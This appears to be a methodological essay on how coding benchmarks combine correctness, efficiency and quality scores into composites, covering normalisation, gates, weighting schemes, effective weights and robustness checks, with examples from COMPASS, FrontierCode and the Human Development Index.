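Gemini moves from second to first with either normalisation. The three models' quality scores range only from 89.2 to 93.2, while their efficiency scores range from 35.4 to 93.0. Min–max scaling stretches both ranges to 0 to 1, so o4-mini-high loses as much for a quality score 4 points below the best as Claude Opus 4 loses for failing most of the efficiency tests.

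The ranking of two strong models also depends on which other models are included, even weak ones. If we add a fourth model that matches Claude Opus 4 on correctness and efficiency but has a quality score of 40, the 4-point gap in quality becomes a small part of the range, and o4-mini-high takes first place again, by 0.98 to 0.93. With z-scores, it wins by 0.90 to 0.81. Welsch concludes that normalisations based on the observed values are unsuitable for comparisons over time, and coding leaderboards add new models every few weeks.

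Scaling scores against a fixed reference keeps a model's score from changing when another model is added to the study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers whether they would merge AI-written patches, and included the reference patches for the same tasks. The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%, meaning its patches were accepted half as often as the reference patches.

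However, the normalised score depends on a good estimate of the reference value. If the maintainers had accepted 60% of the reference patches, the same model would score 57%. METR also normalised the automated-test pass rates, but their reference value was 100%, so they didn't change. If 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and 34% are merged, the gap is 26 points before normalisation and 10 points after it. Both figures are correct, but only the first includes the effect of the maintainers' general strictness.

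Speed is usually measured against an existing program. One Terminal-Bench task, which Cognition reprints, asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A solution has to run at least 5,000 times faster, measured by the geometric mean of the speedups over several inputs. The geometric mean is a sensible choice because the reference program then affects how hard it is to reach 5,000, but not how two solutions compare. Suppose program A takes 1 second on one input and 4 on another, and program B takes 2 and 1. Against a reference that takes 4 seconds on each, the arithmetic mean speedups are 2.5 for A and 3.0 for B. Against one that takes 8 seconds and 1 second, they are 4.1 and 2.5, which puts A ahead. By the geometric mean, B is ahead by a factor of 1.41 both times.

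Some designers avoid units by replacing scores with ranks, but this also has a drawback, because how two models compare can then depend on whether a third is included. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants, whose levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the pollutants rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, yet two are lower in the third year than in the first. If the years were models and the pollutants were components, each model would beat one rival on two of the three components and lose to the other rival on two. Ranking all three models together produces a tie, and removing any one of them breaks it.

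### What one component is worth in another

Every formula for combining components implies an exchange rate, which is how much of one component makes up for the loss of a point on another. For a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the total stays the same if

Δx₂ = −(w₁ / w₂) Δx₁.

A weighted sum trades one component for another at a constant rate. In the invented composite 0.6 × T + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × J, one point on the tests (T) is worth three points of style (S), whether the model passes 5% of tests or 95%.

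A weighted geometric mean is x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂, with weights that add up to 1. Its logarithm is w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, and this stays the same for small changes if

Δx₂ = −(w₁ / w₂) × (x₂ / x₁) Δx₁.

The exchange rate between components now depends on the model's scores, and a point on a component is worth more when the model scores low on it. For a model that scores 60 on tests and 90 on style, one test point is worth 4.5 style points. If its test score were 20, one test point would be worth 13.5 style points.

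Changing the formula can matter less than these rates suggest. With a weighted sum, model A, which scores 60, 90 and 70, beats model B, which scores 66, 70 and 65, by 68.0 to 66.6. With a geometric mean and the same weights, A still wins, but its lead shrinks to 67.1 to 66.6 because its style score makes up for less of its weakness on the tests.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution describes how easily a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. It is infinite for a sum and 1 for a geometric mean. Welsch calls the geometric mean relatively prudent for this reason, but notes that even an elasticity of 1 may allow too much compensation. The geometric mean also needs a scale with a true zero. If one component is zero, the whole score is zero, so a designer who sets the lowest rating at 0 instead of 1 implicitly adds a gate.

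When components are added, high scores on some can offset failure on another. Ghalandarian and colleagues, for example, used a composite for C# code with five equally weighted components. One is correctness, and the other four include low complexity, shallow nesting and consistent style. A program that fails every test could therefore score 80 out of 100.

The four models' actual scores were much lower, averaging between 37.7 and 40.8, even though nearly all their programs passed. If the correctness part is the share of tests passed, it provided almost 20 of those points, and the other four parts provided about 20 out of a possible 80. A program that failed every test but was typical on the other four parts would then score about 20.

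Compensation did happen, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed two tasks, passing none of the tests on one and 75% on the other, yet these two programs averaged 44.0, against 40.05 for all its programs. Correctness contributed about 7.5 points to that 44.0, so the other components contributed about 36.5, far more than usual. Two programs are too few to show a pattern, but they show that the formula can rate failed code above working code.

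First place in this ranking may depend on how much credit failed programs receive. Grok 3 has the highest average, 40.8. Scoring every failed program as zero would lower Gemini's average to 39.0. Grok 3 would then fall behind Gemini if its four failed programs had originally averaged more than about 38.

The fifth part is also unclear. In the key to the formula it is listed as "professionalism", which covers documentation comments and checks for missing values. An earlier list of the parts has "performance" instead, and a later passage describes normalising performance against a baseline of 10,000 nanoseconds. Readers can't tell whether a slow program loses points. Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights and the shape of the speed curve are design choices, and suggest calibrating the weights with experts.

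### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from adding to multiplying happened in 2010. The United Nations Development Programme ranks countries by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Until then it was an average of three normalised components, so a country could make up for any loss of life expectancy with enough income. The 2010 version is a geometric mean:

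HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3).

E is the education component. H is (life expectancy − 20) / 63.2, and Y is ln(income / 163) / ln(108,211 / 163), where income is in dollars per person. Under the new formula, the arbitrary choice of a maximum life expectancy no longer affects the ranking. Raising it divides every country's H by the same number, which can't change a ranking by geometric mean. The choice of minimum values can still change the ranking.

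Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, calculated the exchange rates. An extra year of life raises H by a fraction 1 / (life expectancy − 20), and an extra dollar raises Y by a fraction 1 / (income × ln(income / 163)). The index therefore treats an extra year as equal to

income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

dollars of annual income per person. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, so a year of life was worth about 50 cents. In Qatar, with $79,426 and 76 years, it was worth about $8,800. Ravallion objected that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could rise in the index with very little economic growth. He also thought the index valued schooling far too highly, and argued that a different formula could limit compensation without these results.

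Jeni Klugman, who directed the 2010 report, and two colleagues replied in 2011 that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, and that its exchange rates are not prices for human life. Where incomes are extremely low, a little more money can greatly expand what people are able to do.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the index puts a price on life, but it doesn't explain why the rate should be 50 cents. Most of the gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar comes from using the logarithm of income, which the old index did too. A plain average with the 2010 limits would value a year of life at about 10% of income in every country, which is $18 in Zimbabwe and $8,200 in Qatar. The fall from $18 to 50 cents comes from multiplying the components, and is steep because Zimbabwe's income was only just above the minimum of $163. With a minimum of $100, which the index has used since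 2011, the year would be worth $3.70. The result depends on where the zero of the scale is set, and a coding composite that multiplies normalised scores will have the same problem whenever a model is close to the bottom of a scale.

### Formulas that both add and multiply

A sum is safe when someone moves the zero of a component, and a product is safe when someone changes its unit. A formula that mixes the two can lose both protections. Suppose a composite is

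correctness × quality + speed.

Suppose a composite score multiplies a model's first component by its quality score, then adds its speed score. Model A has 0.9 on the first component, 0.5 on quality and 0.3 on speed, and model B has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, so A leads by 0.75 to 0.74. Subtracting 0.1 from both quality scores puts B ahead by 0.68 to 0.66. Halving both speed scores instead also puts B ahead, by 0.64 to 0.60. The ranking therefore depends on the zero of the quality scale and the unit of the speed scale, and the formula's designer has to justify both.

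The trade-off between correctness and speed is also odd, because it depends on the quality score. One point of correctness is worth 0.5 points of speed for model A, whose quality score is 0.5, and 0.9 points for model B, whose quality score is 0.9. A designer may want speed to matter less, relative to correctness, in well-written programs, but few designers of mixed formulas say so.

Additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, can test such assumptions. Researchers collect people's judgements of whole combinations, then check whether the components can be scaled so that their sums match those judgements. For code, a researcher could prepare nine programs, one for each combination of three levels of correctness and three of quality, and ask maintainers which they prefer in each of the 36 pairs.

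The judgements have to meet several conditions. The preferences must form a consistent order, better quality must be preferable at every level of correctness, and higher correctness must be preferable at every level of quality. The preferences must also satisfy double cancellation. Suppose maintainers prefer low correctness with fair quality to medium correctness with poor quality, so the step from poor to fair quality outweighs the step from low to medium correctness. Suppose they also prefer medium correctness with good quality to high correctness with fair quality, so the next step up in quality outweighs the next step up in correctness. Together the two quality steps should outweigh the two correctness steps, so maintainers should prefer low correctness with good quality to high correctness with poor quality. If they consistently don't, no choice of scales for the two components will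 give sums that match their preferences.

Two technical conditions also apply. The levels must be adjustable finely enough to match each other, and no component can be infinitely more important than another. With three or more components, the exchange rate between any two must not depend on the rest, which rules out the mixed formula above.

If all the conditions hold, there are scales f and g for which f(correctness) + g(quality) reproduces the preferences. This doesn't favour adding over multiplying, because exponentiating the sum gives a product with the same ranking. The judgements can, however, determine the shapes of f and g. Adding the raw scores is right if both are straight lines, and a geometric mean is right if both are logarithms. Neither Bantel and colleagues nor Ghalandarian and colleagues collected such judgements, so their formulas may be reasonable but lack this support.

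### Gates

If no amount of good style can make up for a program that deletes the user's data, a sum won't work, because one component would need infinitely more weight than the other. The usual solution is a gate, such as the PETSc framework's rule that programs that don't compile score zero.

FrontierCode, in which coding agents change real open-source projects and maintainers' criteria decide whether the changes are fit to merge, combines a gate with a weighted sum. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, divide the criteria into blockers, which would stop a maintainer from merging, and non-blockers, such as readability and type safety. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tasks and rubrics, a solution that meets all the blockers scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blockers. If p is the share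 of attempts that pass and q is the average position of the passing attempts within that range, from 0 to 1, the score is

p × (0.7 + 0.3 × q).

Quality doesn't add to the score of a failed solution, but it can make up for a lower pass rate. A model that passes 50% of the tasks with minimum quality scores 35. One that passes 40% with full quality scores 40 and ranks higher, although it delivers fewer changes that a maintainer would merge. A model with full quality can pass 30% fewer tasks than a rival with minimum quality and still tie.

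The same formula gives limits on the pass rate behind a published score. In Cognition's own results, Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 at its launch in October 2026 with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. If Cognition's scores have the same 70% floor, Opus passed between 45.5% and 65.0% of its attempts, and Astra between 42.8% and 61.1%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone can't show which model passed more. Under the same assumption, Grok 4.7, which scored 28.6%, passed at most 40.9%, fewer than either.

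The choice of which criteria are blockers can matter more than any weight. One task in the first version asked for a function that prints warnings, and for every existing warning message in the program to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but a blocker required the whole message to go through the function, so the solution scored zero. Lu, Pan and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since the lines would end up in different places if someone later redirected the warnings. If the criterion had not been a blocker, the solution would have lost at most 30 points for the same fault.

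The number of blockers also affects the score. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, would pass 60% of tasks with ten blockers and 49% of tasks with fourteen. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blockers than its predecessor, so part of any fall in scores between the versions could come from the extra blockers rather than harder programming.

All-or-nothing grading makes every criterion a gate and widens the score gaps between strong models. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to this rule for its questions about codebases, which have about 10.5 criteria each. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met 90% of them would answer 33% of questions fully, and one that met 95% would answer 58%. The gap between them would grow from 5 points to 25 with the same answers. Criteria for the same question are probably related, which would reduce the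 effect. The two agents would stay in the same order on this benchmark, but the wider gap would give the benchmark more influence on the average of three benchmarks.

Gates also magnify the effect of mistakes in the checks. If a test wrongly rejects a solution, the solution loses 20 points when the test has a weight of 20%, but its entire score when the test is a gate. Designers should therefore use gates only for requirements that can't be traded against anything else, and only with checks that rarely go wrong.

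Publishing the pass rate beside a gated score lets readers separate the formula's two parts. Lu, Pan and colleagues published both for the first version of FrontierCode, but others may omit the pass rate when they republish results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts only the score and notes that it leaves out the pass rate, so its readers can't tell a model that passes more tasks from one that passes fewer but writes tidier solutions.

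## Set the weights and calculate what they do

Components that don't serve as gates need weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a joint work with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, places weighting sixth in a sequence of ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the variables.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Examine how the variables relate to each other.
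5. Normalise them.
6. Weight and aggregate them.
7. Test how robust the result is.
8. Go back to the details behind the total.
9. Link the total to other variables.
10. Present it.

A benchmark can have missing data even when it seems complete, which makes step three easy to overlook. For example, scoring a safety refusal as zero replaces an unknown result with the worst possible one.

For step six, the handbook covers eight ways to choose weights and compares the country rankings that different methods produce for one technology index.

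### Where weights come from

Equal weights still involve judgement, because their effect depends on how the authors divided the subject into indicators. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance*, for example, gives 166 indicators the same weight. Since 57 of them concern the environment, the environment gets 34% of the total weight, and a longer list of environmental indicators would have given it more.

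The grouping of components also affects the weights in COMPASS, a benchmark in which Meaden and colleagues average correctness, efficiency and quality. If they had treated correctness and efficiency as two halves of one component, quality would have had a weight of a half instead of a third, and o4-mini-high's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have shrunk from 1.8 points to 0.35. Equal weights make a point worth the same on every component, which is misleading when the points aren't comparable.

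Authors who don't want equal weights often ask experts to set them. One method is budget allocation, in which each expert distributes 100 points among the components. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses expert weights for a benchmark of 129 tasks reconstructed from real sessions between users and coding agents. An LLM judge grades each result from 0 to 2 on eleven dimensions. The experts considered how much a defect in each dimension would hinder people in completing the task, using the result and maintaining it later. They gave accuracy 50%, code quality 35% and user experience 15%, then divided each share among its dimensions. For example, doing what the user asked has a weight of 22.5%, and adding useful extra features has a weight of 2.5%.

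Such weights reflect the priorities of the experts who set them. Shi and colleagues argue that the weights match what users care about because they preserve the experts' priorities. This argument is partly circular, since the weights came from those priorities. The researchers also counted the reasons human annotators gave for preferring one result to another. Extra features came up in 10.8% of the explanations and repair effort in 4.6%, yet the experts gave repair effort twice the weight of extra features. The experts may well be right, because people can mention something often without caring much about it, but a different panel could have chosen different weights.

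The benchmark's other evidence also doesn't establish what the weights should be, such as whether accuracy should get 50% or 40%. Agents that revised their work with feedback from the rubric gained 10.05 points on average, but the same rubric produced the feedback and graded the revisions.

Expert weights also mislead when the experts answer the wrong question. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that in budget allocation experts rate how important each component is, while a weighted sum uses their answers as exchange rates between components. It would be better to ask experts how many points of code quality make up for a loss of ten points of accuracy. With weights of 50% for accuracy and 35% for code quality, the answer is 14.3. An expert who finds that unreasonable should change the weights.

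Principal components analysis derives the weights from the data and gives more weight to scores that correlate with each other. In COMPASS, the loadings on the first principal component would translate into weights of 46% for correctness, 46% for efficiency and 8% for quality. Those weights are reasonable for a measure of one ability but not for an index, which should not give a score a low weight just because it covers something the others don't.

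Paruolo and colleagues mention an index of market regulation whose developers replaced this method with a simpler, more transparent one. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* describes a compromise for data-driven weights in general, in which experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight and an algorithm picks the values within those limits that best separate the units. This keeps the weights compatible with the theory behind the index, but a component that separates models well may still be unimportant.

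When there is an outcome to predict, a regression can estimate the weights. *Disentangling the value equation* uses several health outcomes that matter to patients to predict their health-related quality of life. Each weight estimates how much quality of life changes with one health outcome while the others stay the same. For code, the regression could predict whether maintainers merge a patch. These weights have the clearest meaning, but they apply only to the chosen outcome, and with little data they mostly reflect chance.

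Another approach gives each unit the weights that produce its highest score. The score is the unit's result as a share of the best result any unit achieves with the same weights. A low score is hard to dispute because no other weights would have raised it. The handbook calls one version "benefit of the doubt", which belongs to a family of methods called data envelopment analysis (DEA). *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* uses DEA to combine 16 indicators for 393 municipalities, because people disagree about what makes a good life.

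High scores mean much less when each model is scored with the weights that favor it most, because a model can get one by doing well on a single component. In COMPASS, o4-mini-high would score 1 with all the weight on correctness. With all the weight on quality, Gemini would score 1 and Claude Opus 4 would score 0.99, although Claude Opus 4 passed only 35% of the efficiency tests. Limiting the weights reduces the problem. If every component must get at least a fifth of the total weight, Claude Opus 4's score drops to 0.84, but o4-mini-high and Gemini still tie.

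Prices are the last source of weights. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark of freelance programming tasks, weights each task by what it paid. The score is the share of the available money that a model would have earned, which is easy to understand and requires no panel of experts. But pay also depends on the client's budget and deadline, and a cheap security fix can matter more than an expensive redesign. Prices also apply to whole tasks, and a client who pays $500 for a feature doesn't state how much of that money is for readable code.

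Unequal prices also make a score noisier. If 99 tasks paid $100 each and one paid $10,000, that one task would make up about half the score. For a model with the same chance of solving every task, the score would be about as noisy as a plain average over four tasks.

### Effective weights

A component's effective weight is its share of the variation in composite scores, which shows how much the component affects the composite. Nominal weights don't show this, because a component on which all models score about the same does little to separate them, even with a large nominal weight.

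For a composite C = Σ w_i x_i, the variance of C is its covariance with itself, which splits into one term per component:

var(C) = cov(Σ w_i x_i, C) = Σ w_i cov(x_i, C).

Dividing by var(C) gives shares that add up to 1. The effective weight of component i is therefore

e_i = w_i cov(x_i, C) / var(C).

According to Paruolo and colleagues, Stanley and Wang introduced this measure into psychometrics in 1968. The covariance in it can be written as

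cov(x_i, C) = Σ_j w_j ρ_ij σ_i σ_j,

where σ is a standard deviation and ρ_ij is the correlation between components i and j. A component thus gains influence from a large nominal weight, a wide spread of scores, and positive correlations with the other components.

Effective and nominal weights differ even in the simplest case. If the three components of the invented composite 0.6 × T + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × J had the same spread and were uncorrelated, the effective weights would be proportional to the squares of the nominal ones. Tests (T) would account for 0.36 / 0.44, or 82%, of the variation, and the other two components for 9% each.

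COMPASS has equal nominal weights, but its components have very different spreads. With the neutral version of the prompt, the standard deviations are 28.0 for correctness, 40.4 for efficiency and 9.4 for quality. Correctness and efficiency have a pooled correlation of 0.655, and quality hardly correlates with either. Because the weights are equal, they cancel, and each component's share is proportional to its variance plus its covariances with the other two. For quality this is

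9.4² + 0.089 × 28.0 × 9.4 + 0.022 × 40.4 × 9.4 = 120.

The same sum is 1,548 for correctness and 2,381 for efficiency. The effective weights are therefore about 38% for correctness, 59% for efficiency and 3% for quality.

These figures are approximate because the inputs come from two tables. The standard deviations cover only the neutral prompt, while the correlations cover all four. Together they imply a standard deviation of 21.2 for the composite, close to the 22.5 that Meaden and colleagues report.

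A more important limitation is that the effective weights describe variation across submissions, not across models. The same calculation with the three models' average scores gives 30% for correctness, 72% for efficiency and −2% for quality. An effective weight is negative when a component tends to be lower where the total is higher. Here, o4-mini-high has the highest total but the lowest quality score. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, but quality clearly contributes little to the differences between their total scores.

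Quality still affects the gap between the top two models. Correctness and efficiency put o4-mini-high 3.1 points ahead of Gemini, and quality reduces that lead by 1.3 points. An effective weight is an average over all the models in the comparison, so a component with almost no effective weight can still determine which of two close models ranks higher. For a close pair, it is more useful to multiply each component's nominal weight by the difference between the two models' scores on it.

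Each component of COMPASS would account for a third of the variation across submissions if the nominal weights were about 18% for correctness, 13% for efficiency and 69% for quality. Gemini would then rank first, but one point of quality would count as much as almost four points of correctness, which few developers would accept. For a given set of scores, choosing how many points of one component offset a point of another also fixes each component's share of the variation, so the two can't be set independently.

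Equal weights are correct if one point of quality is meant to be worth as much as one point of correctness. Quality still has little influence on the result because the models hardly differ on it. Its small effective weight is then not a mistake, but it is wrong to tell readers that quality makes up a third of the result.

### The same gap in well-known rankings

Paruolo and colleagues examined six established indices with a related measure, which they call the main effect. It is the share by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed:

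S_i = var(E[C | x_i]) / var(C).

When a component's relationship to the index is linear, its main effect is the squared correlation between them. Unlike an effective weight, a main effect can't be negative, and it also works for curved relationships. But main effects add up to more than 1 when components overlap, because the same variation is counted for several components.

In their example, a dean averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, which all have the same spread. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The main effect is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so a researcher could complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications. The effective weights are closer, at 23% for publications and 39% for each of the other two. Equal weights can therefore favour correlated components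 even when all the components have the same spread.

The table gives their results for the 2009 Human Development Index and the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, two of the six indices.

| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Human Development Index | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
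| Human Development Index | School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| Human Development Index | Income | 33% | 0.84 |
| University ranking | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| University ranking | Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
| University ranking | Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 |
| University ranking | Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 |
| University ranking | International students | 5% | 0.16 |
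| University ranking | International staff | 5% | 0.12 |

In the Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same main effect. The index's components correlate at between 0.70 and 0.81, so they rank countries similarly. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, employers' opinions had half the weight of the staff-to-student ratio, the ranking's key measure of teaching, but more than twice its main effect.

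Their overall measure of the gap is somewhat biased against the indices. It compares ratios of main effects with ratios of nominal weights, but main effects depend on squared weights. If two components are unrelated and have equal spread, weights in a ratio of 3 to 1 give main effects in a ratio of 9 to 1. The measure would therefore show a gap even where nothing had gone wrong. This doesn't explain the results in the table, where components with quite different weights have similar main effects.

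Changing the weights often can't give each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the nominal weights that would do so for the five indices that used a weighted sum. Four would have needed negative weights, which would penalise a country or university for doing well on a component.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) extended the method in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* and applied it to the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and minerals. The index's developers gave reporting practices 40% of the weight and three other components, including safeguards, 20% each, but reporting had only 30% of the total influence and safeguards had 28%. Because the components correlate at up to 0.82, restoring the intended balance would take a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards. When the researchers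 allowed only positive weights, almost all the weight went to reporting, and South Africa fell 31 places.

The Good Country Index rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world. Its seven components have equal weights of 14.3%, but culture had an influence of 23.5%, while international peace and security had only 1.7% because it correlates negatively with the other six. Changing the weights to even out the influence moved Sudan up 86 places. Becker and colleagues see negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite earlier work that recommended publishing such components side by side instead of adding them.

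The Water Retention Index rates how well landscapes hold water. Its five components each have a weight of 20%, but their influence on the index ranges from 10% to 31%. Because the components correlate only weakly, it was easy to make their influence equal by changing the weights to values between 10% and 29%.

These cases suggest that when the components of a coding composite correlate strongly, authors have little control over each one's influence, but the ranking won't depend much on the weights. When the components hardly correlate, as with quality and the other two components in COMPASS, authors can produce almost any balance, and the ranking depends on which one they choose.

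### Why rough weights may be good enough

The best defence of hand-set weights comes from research on prediction. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared weights that regression had fitted to an outcome with weights that nobody had fitted at all. He used five datasets:

- The scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of a personality test, to predict whether doctors would diagnose psychosis or neurosis.
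- Ten facts about 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois, to predict their first-year grades. The judges were other Illinois students.
- The same students and facts, with judges from the University of Oregon.
- Test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college for 111 Oregon graduate students, to predict how their teachers would later rate them.
- The size, shape and greyness of ellipses, to predict values that the experimenters had calculated from these three properties.

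Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each dataset, fixing only the signs so that every component counted in the right direction. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome. The regression column shows the correlation for fitted weights on new cases, and the last column shows the highest correlation that any weights could achieve on the cases at hand.

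| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

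Equal weights beat the average human judge every time. On new cases, they also predicted grades and teachers' ratings better than regression did, but they were clearly worse at predicting diagnosis. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Dawes estimates that regression may need 15 to 20 observations per component before its weights outperform equal ones. The diagnosis data had 78 patients per component, while the grades data had nine students per component.

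By that estimate, a composite with eight components would need between 120 and 160 models with a measured outcome. Few benchmarks test that many models, so regression weights for coding composites would often be worse than equal weights.

Dawes explains the results by a "flat maximum", meaning that predictions hardly get worse as the weights move away from the best ones. He argues that people are good at choosing what to measure and knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining the measurements in their heads. Any consistent formula with the right signs avoids that weakness.

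Samuel Wilks had proved a related result in 1938. With enough positively correlated components, almost any two sets of positive weights give nearly the same composite. Two components with equal spread are enough to see why. If they correlate at ρ, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

That is 0.80 when the components are unrelated, 0.93 when they correlate at 0.5, and only 0.50 when they correlate at −0.5.

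*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights. Suppose k unrelated components predict an outcome, the components and the outcome all have a standard deviation of 1, and the true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If every component is weighted 0.5, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between 0.5 and the true coefficients. Each squared difference averages 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48 of the outcome's variance. The paper gives k/96, which is half the correct value. With three components, the expected loss is 6.3% of the variance instead of 3.1%.

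The assumption also fails for longer lists, because four unrelated components with such coefficients would on average explain more than 100% of the variance. The loss is still modest for short lists, and Dawes's data don't depend on the theorem.

### Do coding composites meet the conditions?

For this defence to hold, Wainer requires that the components correlate positively and that each is scored in the right direction, and he advises leaving out any component whose direction is unclear. Dawes adds that the components must be standardised first, since adding a test score to a grade average without doing so "would be nonsensical". Both also judge weights by how well they predict an outcome.

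*Trace2Eval* meets the condition on correlations very well. Across its 19 combinations of a model and an agent program, the correlation is 0.96 between accuracy and code quality, 0.86 between accuracy and user experience, and 0.76 between code quality and user experience. Applying the expert weights to the three published scores gives effective weights of about 55%, 25% and 21%. User experience counts for more than its nominal 15% because its scores vary most.

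With correlations this high, the experts' weights hardly matter. A composite with equal weights correlates with the expert-weighted one at 0.99. The top six combinations stay in the same order, and none of the 19 moves more than three places. Some of this agreement may arise because the same model judges all eleven dimensions, and a strong result on one could raise its grades on the others. The 19 combinations also involve only ten models.

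Close results can depend on details of the weighting. With the agent program OpenHands and weights of 50, 35 and 15%, GPT-5.6 sol scores 88.6 and Fable 5 scores 88.5. The published totals are 87.5 and 89.0, which puts Fable 5 ahead. The likely reason is that the weights vary from task to task. When a dimension doesn't apply to a task or has no valid grade, it is dropped and the remaining weights are scaled up.

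COMPASS doesn't meet the condition nearly as well. Its correctness and quality scores correlate at 0.089, so if they had equal spreads, a composite that doubled the weight on correctness would correlate at only 0.83 with one that doubled the weight on quality. Correlations across models can be negative. In the study of 73 models by Huang and colleagues, those that solved more competition problems generally also had more style violations. If a composite adds correctness and tidiness in such a case, its weights matter a great deal, as they do in the Good Country Index.

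The Maintainability Index and patch length in Zibaeirad's formula don't meet the condition on direction. The index drops when error handling makes a program more reliable, and it isn't clear whether longer patches are better. By Wainer's rule, such components should have no weight until somebody has checked how they relate to an outcome.

Few coding composites have an outcome to predict. Dawes thought equal weights were defensible even without one, provided people agree on what matters and whether higher or lower is better on each measure. In his example, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974 and met fierce opposition. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers better than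 the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

In that case the ratings mostly determined the choice. All but eight bullets were worse than some rival on both stopping power and risk of harm, so any sensible weights would have put one of those eight first. Likewise, Claude Opus 4 scores below Gemini on all three components of COMPASS, so no positive weights can put it ahead. Weights are needed only to rank models that each beat the other on some component, such as o4-mini-high and Gemini.

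The flat maximum gives little assurance about how those models rank, because it concerns how well a composite predicts across a whole group. Two composites can agree closely on the group and still rank its two best members differently. In the invented example, model A has the tidier code and model B solves more of the tasks. If style and the judge's rating share the remaining weight equally, A wins if tests have less than 68% of the total weight, and B wins if they have more. Nothing in the research on prediction favours 60% over 70%, so an author who publishes A as the winner should also publish the 68% threshold, or vary all the weights at random and report how often A comes first.

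## Test whether the ranking survives, and decide what to publish

The 68% threshold in the invented example comes from varying only the weight on tests. But a composite also depends on the choice of components, normalisation, formula and tasks, and a ranking that survives a change to any one of these may not survive two changes at once. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes two checks for country rankings. Uncertainty analysis varies all the choices together and records how far the ranks move. Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of that movement is due to each choice.

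### Vary all the choices together

For a coding benchmark, the procedure could look like this:

1. List every choice that a competent designer could have made differently, such as the normalisation, the judge model or the score for a refusal, and write down the alternatives.
2. Give each alternative a probability. For weights, set a range.
3. Pick one alternative for each choice at random. Also draw a new set of tasks from the benchmark with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all, and draw from each model's repeated runs in the same way. Use the same tasks for all models.
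4. Calculate the composite and rank the models.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. For each model, report the range of ranks that covers 90% of the repetitions, and for each close pair, how often the leader stays ahead.

The sensitivity analysis calculates the main effect of each choice on a result, such as a model's rank, as Paruolo and colleagues did for components. The main effect is a share of the result's variance. If normalisation has a share of 0.6, fixing the normalisation method would remove 60% of the variance on average. When the choices are independent, the variance not explained by main effects comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Because the analysis also covers tasks and runs, a developer can use the shares to decide whether to debate the weights or write more tasks.

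Benchmark developers who check their rankings usually change one thing at a time. *FinTrace* (2026) tests models on long financial tasks and averages nine metrics, six of which come from an LLM judge. Its developers left out each metric in turn, then split the weight equally between the six judged metrics as a group and the other three, then replaced the mean with the median. The last two changes left about 99% of model pairs in the same order.

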